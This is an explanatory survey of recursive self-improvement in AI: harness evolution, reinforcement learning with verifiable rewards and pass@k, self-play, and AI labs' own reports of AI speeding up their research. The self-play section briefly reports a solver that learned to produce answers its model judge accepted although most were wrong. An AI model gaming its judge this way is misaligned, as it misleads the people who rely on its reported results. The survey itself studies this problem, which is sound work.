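Some evolved harnesses are worse than the ones they replaced. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), two existing methods produced harnesses that scored below the starting one in 12 of 24 comparisons on unseen tasks, by about ten points in the worst case. More testing did not prevent this. The method that ran the most tests was not the best, and the paper's own method, HarnessLens, had the best or equal best result in eight of 12 comparisons with one twenty-fourth of that method's budget. The researchers suspect that lucky gains and unnoticed losses build up over many rounds. They were testing rivals to their own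 method, but they kept each rival's original budget.

Harness evolution can still be worthwhile, because people pay for a better harness once but pay for extra attempts on every task. If a search costs as much as 10,000 attempts and the resulting harness saves one attempt per task, the search recovers its cost after 10,000 tasks. Extra attempts also help only if something can pick out the right answer, and they don't change the improver. But unless a study compares its loop with the original system given extra attempts for the same money, it can't show that the loop found anything the original would have missed.

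### What stays fixed

None of these systems fully controls its own judge. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a framework that lets a robot revise its judge, but they still require an outside evaluator to assess the revision. Like Chen and colleagues, they find few studies showing that a revised improver works better than the old one.

A fixed judge also limits what a system can look for. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on something a machine can check, such as a set of tests or an answer key. Such a system can become very good at passing tests, but it has no basis for keeping an idea whose value the tests don't measure.

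The fixed language model is a different kind of limit. A loop can change what the model reads, which tools it has, how many attempts it makes and how it chooses between them, but every proposal still comes from the same weights. The strength of the model matters, since the same STOP procedure improved results with GPT-4 but worsened them with weaker models. AIDE² used a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, to propose its rewrites and ran its inner agents on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

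Zhang and colleagues point out that their program can edit any of its Python code, so in principle it could build any machine a computer can simulate. The search program with ten operations could also eventually reach every design. In practice, the frozen model determines which edits the system is likely to try. A memory or a better search method can make a rare idea much easier to find, as the eleventh operation did, and this could count as greater creativity. But the runs of 50 to 200 rounds are too short to show that. Most of the changes the researchers describe are methods programmers already use, which the model could have learned about from its training text.

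MetaRSI gives some idea of how much a system gains by also changing its weights. With the whole budget, training the model alone added 3.9 points on average and editing the harness alone added 6.6. Using all three methods in a fixed order added 7.3, hardly more than editing the harness alone. The full system gained more, but this depended on choosing when to train. Access to the weights was not enough by itself to make the system much better, at least for a small model on this budget.

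## Whether language models gain new abilities by training on their own output

Most systems that rewrite their own harness leave the language model's weights unchanged, but training a model on its own output changes them. The model writes many answers to each question, a verifier (a test, a proof checker or another model) picks the better ones, and training makes answers like those more likely. The changed model then writes the answers for the next round. This might give the model new abilities, or only make it produce more often what it could already produce occasionally.

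The most common version is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers each question several times, and a program gives every answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A widely used method, GRPO, then compares each reward, r, with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

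### Counting attempts

To tell new abilities from more reliable old ones, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If training raises p, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 2% to 50%, the model needs an average of two attempts instead of 50, so it finds an answer 25 times as fast. The old model could already solve the problem within 200 attempts about 98% of the time, but the improvement looks like a new ability on a test that allows only one attempt.

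| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Chance of at least one success, rounded.*

When p is zero, the answer never appears, so the verifier cannot select it and the loop cannot find it this way.

A test score is an average over many problems, so it can hide losses on some of them. For example, a model might solve each of two problems in 2% of attempts before training, then solve one in 50% of attempts and the other in none after training. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2% to 25%. With 200 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, it falls from 98% to 50%, because extra attempts don't help with a problem the model can no longer solve.

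### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can improve by training on its own output, even when it is its own verifier, because models are often better at judging answers than at writing them. The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, implies that this training can't create information the model lacks. But a model may contain knowledge that its ordinary answers don't reveal, and training can make that knowledge easier to access. The training shifts probability towards the answers the model rates highest, which Huang and colleagues call sharpening.

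The simplest rating is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. Models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and always choosing the most likely next token can miss the most likely answer. Suppose an answer can begin with A, at 60%, or B, at 40%. A has ten equally likely endings, so each answer that begins with A has a probability of 6%. B has one ending with a probability of 90%, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely token at each step leads to A, and so to an answer with a probability of only 6%.

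Huang and colleagues had models write 50 answers to a question and keep the most probable one, which often worked better than choosing an answer token by token. Training a model on the answers it kept preserved some of this gain without requiring 50 answers each time, so the model reached the same answers with less computation. Their analysis also shows that this kind of training works only if the original model assigns enough probability to good answers, although reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can partly get around this requirement.

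*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model can gain from judging its own answers. Its measure, the generation-verification gap, is the accuracy of the answers the model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 40% of the answers are correct, and the model accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, then 57% of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is 17 points. If it accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero.

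On factual questions, the gap was below one point for every model tested. The largest version of Qwen-2, a family of open models, answered 41% correctly but gained less than 0.3 points from filtering. This makes sense, because recognising the right date of a battle takes the same knowledge as stating it. Small sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, but a model still has to be able to check them, and only the largest models benefited from filtering. The largest Qwen-2 solved 9% of the puzzles and gained 17 points, while the smaller versions gained nothing.

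When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics problems, the gap shrank almost to zero and improvement stopped within two or three rounds, about as quickly for large models as for smaller ones. Part of the first round's gain was only better formatting. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, rose for small k and fell for large k, perhaps because the models failed to identify rare correct answers and training then made those answers less likely.

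### When the original model catches up

A program that checks answers against the correct ones should work better than a model judging itself. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested whether training with such a program extends the range of problems a model can solve. They compared open models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

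| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

*Results for a model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems it had not trained on.*

In this example, training almost tripled the model's score with one attempt but lowered its score with many attempts by about five points. Training doesn't always cause this loss. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same problems, and with 256 attempts, the models trained with three of them scored the same as the original model or slightly higher, by at most 0.6 points.

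They also compared which problems each model solved. The original model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the original solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, five of six problems had at least one answer with sound reasoning. The programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a random guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

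Distillation, a different kind of training in which a teacher model supplies reasoning that the student might never have produced, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A model that learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its original version however many attempts each was given.

Some newer results are consistent with those of Yue and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, a May 2026 paper, trained models to combine familiar instructions in new ways and found that the benefit was mainly in the first answer, with comparable performance when more attempts were allowed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, the original model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the original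 had failed. The team therefore cancelled a longer training run, which was a sensible decision about its own budget, but it acknowledges that the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

### Evidence of new reach

That team had not tried ProRL, a 2025 training method by Liu and colleagues that trains for longer on a wider range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model used to limit how far the trained model drifts. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL steadily expanded what models could solve on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but the gains levelled off on others.

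Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer a reason why longer training might matter. They calculate that the expected change in a token's score is proportional to the token's current probability. A good but rare token therefore hardly moves at first, while a common token that also earns rewards keeps gaining. Once the common token is close to its maximum, it gains little more, and the rare one can rise when the model happens to sample it. Reach would then shrink early in training and grow later. But the calculation mostly concerns a single token, and in the experiment by Yue and colleagues, reach was still shrinking after 450 steps.

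A steady average can also hide progress. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. After standard training, the model could solve some of them, but as training continued, it lost the ability to solve more and more problems it could solve before. Some of these changes are due to chance. If the model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256, so the unchanged model would solve 40% of such problems on a second run. The paper analyzes this noise and still concludes that training enables the model to solve some new problems.

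The clearest evidence that language models can gain new abilities by training on their own output comes from a controlled experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). The step-by-step solutions to its hardest problems were too long for the model's output limit, so the model had to use shortcuts to solve them. The original model almost never produced a complete solution, even in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it reliably found one within 16. Fine-tuning the model only on its own successful answers produced faster gains at first, but these levelled off while reinforcement learning kept improving the model.

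Training can teach a model to solve a problem that it almost never gets right, without the model having to solve that problem during training, by rewarding it for the separate steps. For example, a problem might take three steps, each of which the model gets right 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem in one attempt in a million, and 1,024 attempts would include a correct solution only 0.1% of the time. But on easier problems that need just one of the steps, the model succeeds often enough to learn. If training on these raises its success at each step to 50%, it will solve the whole problem in 12.5% of attempts, and 16 attempts will include a correct solution 88% of the time.

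Several experiments are consistent with this explanation. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, using arrangements of operations that were new to them. They learned arrangements that split the work evenly before they learned deeper, lopsided ones, some of which remained difficult. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (December 2025), reinforcement learning taught small models to chain skills together if earlier training had taught them the individual skills. Otherwise, it only amplified what they could already do.

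*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of joined problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary training. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the ordinarily trained model would have caught up with more attempts.

A model may need outside help to learn to solve problems when it has no easier related problems to learn from. Cai and colleagues gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond that limit and continued with reinforcement learning. They did this three times, using about 60 problems in all. Across five models, standard training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8. The teacher supplied very few solutions, but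 the models were no longer learning only from their own output.

Each side of the dispute is partly right. Standard training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes a model faster at solving problems it could already solve, though the survey judges that the severity of this limit depends on the original model, the task and the length of training. A model seems most likely to gain new abilities when the training problems get gradually harder and it already has the component skills. Yue's and Cai's groups both used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the results could differ for larger ones.

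### What a verifier adds

The data-processing inequality applies to a closed loop. An outside verifier opens the loop because its verdicts depend on something other than the model. Each right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information. It carries the full bit if the model succeeds half the time, 0.14 bits on average if the model succeeds 2% of the time, and nothing if the model never succeeds, because the verdict is then certain in advance. A teacher's written solution contains far more information, which helps explain how about 60 examples could achieve what many verdicts had not.

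Checking a model's output against the rules of a game or of logic can be useful even if the model has already read all the rules. A proof checker, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Its verdicts help because working out the consequences of the rules takes computation that the model hasn't done or would do unreliably. An experiment can settle questions that the model's training text doesn't, such as whether a new alloy cracks at low temperature, and no amount of checking by the model can replace that measurement.

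Training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. Song and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models deteriorated as they trained on generated data, a process known as model collapse. Rare answers are especially likely to disappear. If one kind of answer makes up 1% of a model's output, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of it. A new model that learns only from that sample will probably never produce it, and later rounds can't restore it. Common answers are much less likely to be lost, so the output becomes more uniform with each generation.

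Song and colleagues also cite work showing that a reliable verifier can prevent this deterioration. But checking for correctness doesn't necessarily preserve the variety of a model's solutions. If the model has five sound ways to solve a problem and one is slightly more common, the verifier accepts all five, and training may still concentrate on that one. Yue and colleagues found the narrowing even though their verifier checked answers against the correct ones. When they made the trained model's output more random to match the variety of the original's, it still solved fewer problems than the original when both were given many attempts, so more predictable output alone does not explain the lost solutions.

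### Self-play with rules and with a judge

In self-play, a model sets its own tasks or plays against itself. The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind that learned Go without any human games. Yue and colleagues contrast it with reinforcement learning for language models. Programs like AlphaGo Zero started from scratch but could keep improving with no explicit upper bound.

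Part of the difference is that Go has far fewer possible moves than language has possible sentences. A language model needs the habits it learned from human text to write anything sensible, but these habits also keep its output close to that text. Self-play also keeps supplying useful problems. A program playing an equal opponent can learn from every game, because one side wins and the other loses. As the program improves, so does its opponent, and strategies that used to win begin to fail. A language model that trains on a fixed set of problems eventually solves some every time and others never, and then it learns from neither.

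Self-play for language models is meant to restore that supply. One copy of the model writes problems and another tries to solve them, ideally at a difficulty where the solver succeeds about half the time. In programming, running the code can determine whether an answer is right. The loop then resembles self-play in Go, because neither copy can change the result by writing persuasively.

If the model itself judges the answers, the solver can learn to produce answers the judge accepts, even when they are wrong. In the experiment mentioned earlier, a model was trained through this kind of self-play, and its judge accepted 94% of its answers although only 20% were correct. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 1,250 papers, call this a self-confirming loop and connect it with weak verifiers. Go programs avoid the problem because the rules of the game decide who wins. When a model is the judge,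 an opponent's growing skill is useful only if the judge can recognise it.

So self-play can produce new ideas, but they come from search against a standard that the players can't change. Like any fixed standard, it also limits the search, and nobody has a rule as firm as Go's for judging a scientific question.

### What pass@k cannot settle

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines capability expansion strictly, as solving at least one problem that the original model could not solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this is almost impossible. A language model normally gives every next token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any answer short enough to fit, just as the program with ten operations would eventually reach every design. Some sampling settings, including the one Yue and colleagues used, do make p exactly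 zero by discarding unlikely tokens, but it would be odd for a model's abilities to depend on a setting that anyone can switch off.

A better test of whether a model has gained an ability is whether it can now solve problems that it couldn't solve before in a realistic number of attempts. By that standard, most of the gains that Yue and colleagues measured are gains in speed, meaning that the model needs fewer attempts. The controlled experiment with shortcuts does show a new ability, since 1,024 attempts were not enough before training and 16 were enough afterwards. But even 1,024 failures show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success on each attempt was below about 0.3%.

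The measure can also understate the importance of a gain in speed. It counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt that is. A chemist who has 200 proposed syntheses but can afford to test only three would find a 2% success rate almost useless and a 50% rate very valuable.

Pass@k also does not show how a model reached its answer. An invalid shortcut counts as a success if the result is right, while an elegant new proof of a problem that the old model could already solve doesn't raise the score. Park and colleagues recorded the structure of each solution and found combinations that a success rate would not have shown.

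A model that solves more problems may be no better at producing its own successor. Researchers could check this with a swap test, in which the old and new models each write and select training data for identical copies of a third model, with the same budget, and the results are compared. A sharpened model might do worse than the original because its answers are more often correct but less varied.

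## What AI laboratories report: faster work or better ideas

The companies that build the leading AI models keep their old ones, so they are well placed to run swap tests. Most of what they publish, though, covers how fast their code runs, how much of their work AI does and, occasionally, a result that an AI system reached largely by itself. Nearly all the figures come from the companies' own staff, and in several cases a company's own model did the scoring. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 1,250 papers, borrow terms from Anthropic's account of its work but don't treat it as evidence. They point out that outsiders see only what the laboratories choose to publish, so the most advanced work is the hardest for them to see.

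Still, these companies are where AI systems help build their successors on a large scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

### Faster code for training models

AlphaEvolve, an AI system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it ran on. AlphaEvolve starts from a working program and has Gemini models propose changes to it. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. One of the programs it worked on decides how to split certain large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. Google DeepMind reported that this part of training became 23% faster and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

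The two percentages are far apart because these multiplications take up only about a twentieth of the training time. Gemini did help to train a later Gemini slightly faster, but the gain was only in speed, since Google could have trained the same model with the old code in about 1% more time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports much larger gains on an artificial task. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speedup of real training, because it depends heavily on how much the starting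 code can be improved.

This comes close to a swap test, since every model starts from the same code. It is good evidence that Mythos Preview is a better improver than Opus 4, at least for this kind of program, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the two models had the same time and computing power. But it doesn't show that Opus 4 helped make Mythos Preview better, which recursion would require.

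The jump from 3 to 52 could also have happened without any ideas that were beyond the earlier model, because speedups multiply. Suppose the code allows ten changes, each of which makes it 1.5 times as fast regardless of the others. A model that finds three of them makes the code 3.4 times as fast, and a model that finds all ten makes it 58 times as fast. The later model's speedup would be 17 times as large, even though it found only about three times as many changes. The earlier model might have found the other seven in a longer run, which Anthropic could check by giving Opus 4 more time.

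### How much of the work AI does

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its main codebase. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude, and thinks the true share is higher because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

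In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic also added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated what an eightfold increase would imply for research. If a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive in every economic model Kwa used. Others at METR disagree, and only Claude, an AI model, checked Kwa's mathematics.

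The conclusion depends heavily on that condition. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else held fixed. Eight times as much code then doubles output. If half of that code is padding, the real increase is only fourfold, and output rises by 59%.

Code is only one part of research, so in September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow how much of AI research is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction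 while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), to get these numbers Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI assess its own work, and that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be an artefact of the rating, but the exact figures are less reliable.

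A rise in the share of work that AI leads is also hard to convert into a gain in speed. Suppose a laboratory does 100 tasks a month, all led by people. It then lets AI lead 35 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. AI now leads 26% of the tasks, but people do the same work as before. Some of Claude's work at Anthropic is like this. In April 2026 it made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were a real gain, but they did not save four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

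In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents' total had been below the human one. This figure measures how long the agents ran and doesn't show how much of their work was useful.

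OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. That need for intervention is compatible with the announcement, because OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction. It also helps explain why Naam found reliable unaided success in the company's data only on tasks of about 15 minutes. An agent that needs one correction halfway through a day's work can save a researcher most of the day, but it can't yet run a loop of self-improvement alone.

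### Results that AI systems reached largely alone

AlphaEvolve, the system that sped up Gemini's training, also produced new mathematics. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Anyone can confirm it by working through the algebra. This is a much better candidate for a creative result than a faster routine, because skilled mathematicians had failed to find such a method for more than half a century.

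Matrix multiplication is the most common operation in AI, but the faster training code did not use the new method. It came from a better way of dividing up the work. The new method could in theory help in building better models, because a large matrix can be treated as a 4-by-4 arrangement of smaller ones, and the saving then repeats at every level. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, there are six levels, and the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. On real chips, however, the extra additions and data movement can easily take more time than this saves.

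Anthropic's best-known example is closer to AI research itself. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The test measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked for about a week. If the two scores were 60% and 80%, closing 23% of the gap would mean a score of about 65%, and closing 97% would mean about 79%.

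The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working an ordinary week would put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, but the comparison doesn't show what the two researchers would have achieved in ten weeks. This hardly matters to a laboratory in a hurry, which can run many agents at once, but it matters a great deal when judging whether the agents had better ideas or just tried more of them.

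People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. Loops that search against a single score often have this problem. As a result, Anthropic had no clear way to use the most impressive research in its account in its next model.

More ordinary work did feed back into building models. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the obscure debugging option responsible in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. This helped Anthropic build its models, but a competent person would have found the same option a couple of days later.

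### Choosing what to try

Both companies seem to have more ideas than they can test. Anthropic says that staff working with its latest models have produced far more ideas, projects and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue. In August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its most capable model, Astra. In the following week, the computing power allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss, apparently because researchers had other experiments ready to run.

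If computing power limits how many ideas a laboratory can test, producing more ideas adds little. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, of which ten are good, and can test only 20. If it picks at random, it will find two good ones on average. If AI doubles the list to 200 ideas, of which 20 are good, the laboratory will still find two on average. But if AI makes the laboratory twice as good at picking, it will find four from the original list.

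Anthropic has tested this kind of judgment using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. It selected 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

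The selection strongly favours the models, because the person is known to have gone wrong at each of these moments. An average researcher might also beat a choice selected for being bad. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models faced the same moments. With 129 cases, though, each figure could be off by eight or nine points by chance. The rise suggests that Claude's judgment is improving, but it remains doubtful whether a laboratory would do better by following that judgment.

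So people still make most of the choices. Anthropic says its staff must still give Claude a goal, but no longer a method. At OpenAI, high-level planning remained a very small share of what agents wrote between January and August, even as their use grew in every category of research. This looks much like Yudkowsky's third stage, in which an AI always has improvements to make to its own code, but only people open up new regions of design space.

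Anthropic answers that new regions may matter less than one would think. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that work. The argument resembles Hanson's view that progress consists mostly of small insights. It convincingly explains why a laboratory can speed up without a great leap in creativity.

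It is less convincing about what happens later. Suppose each major new design allows five years of gradual improvement at the human pace, and people find such a design every five years. If AI makes the gradual part five times as fast but does nothing for the major designs, the laboratory will finish improving each design in a year and then wait four years for the next. Over a few decades, it will progress no further than it would have without AI. Anthropic allows for a similar outcome in one of its scenarios, where judgment does not improve with more data and computing power, and further progress requires a new kind of architecture. It considers this scenario unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far kept improving.

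### How much faster the models are improving

The figures so far each describe part of the work. The best outside estimate of the overall effect is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports on the 11-week investigation mentioned earlier. It relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of error, METR estimates about 2 times the earlier rate and thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

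Other estimates for the same company vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 12x | Output per person, October 2026 | Informal staff polls and interviews |
| About 4x | Output per person, March 2026 | Median answer from 130 research staff |
| More than 2x | Output per researcher, spring 2026 | Kwa's calculation from lines of code |
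| At least 1.5x | Pace of progress, September 2026 | Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5 |
| 1.7x | Pace of progress, autumn 2026 | Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9x | Pace of progress since October 2025 | METR, including unreleased models |

According to Infobae, METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. METR had made a related complaint about Anthropic's February risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which cited METR's research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. The review also said the report's argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration well before AI could do all the research.

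Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the overall speedup could be only about two. If half of the work became 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for experiments, stayed the same, the whole would be 1.85 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into one such bottleneck, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI would account for a rise to 1.8 times the earlier pace. The doubling itself may be an overestimate, because the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, which AI has improved at most readily, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

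In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. The same post quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the company's public August risk report with internal data and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

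If we count the whole laboratory as the improver, this is the strongest evidence so far that one round of improvement has raised the capacity for the next. Anthropic's models have helped it build further models sooner. It is unclear whether the laboratory now also finds improvements it would otherwise have missed, because the evidence that would settle this is largely secret. METR says that much of what Anthropic removed from its report was open to several interpretations anyway.

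ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He also mentions METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. According to Infobae, Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully independent contributions would soon matter more.

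A runaway would require the loop to keep raising the pace without more people or computers, so a doubled pace is not yet a runaway. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, ten years of progress at the old rate will take five years. If it is twice the old rate this year, four times next year and eight times the year after, the same progress will take two and a half years. A single year of faster progress fits both patterns. In a blog post, thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that extrapolation assumes the second pattern.

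### When researchers expect the loop to close

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that would set its own research questions and need less human supervision. These are different milestones, because an automated researcher could make a laboratory much more productive while people still decided what to train and when.

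Researchers outside the two companies give a wider range of views. Schlak (2026) interviewed several of them for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He compares the field to image generation a decade ago, when the pictures were poor but the methods that would fix them already existed and could be refined. Clune also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such a system, so he knows the subject unusually well and has a stake in it.

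Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford in March and was about to join OpenAI when Schlak spoke to him, is less sure that self-improvement will ever work without people. He says today's models can't break a broad aim, such as building a superintelligence, into the right smaller tasks, so people still decide which part of the code to improve. He also says the models aren't good enough at judging their own results. He calls verification "the real gap", because a system that can't tell whether its latest change was good may stall after one round.

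The laboratories' results largely fit what Yang says. AlphaEvolve's successes, the 52-fold speedup and the safety experiment all had a score that a computer could calculate, and people had chosen what to score. Progress on Anthropic's test of research judgment is slight evidence against his view, but the judge in that test already knew how each session had ended, whereas a system choosing its next experiment would not know the outcome.

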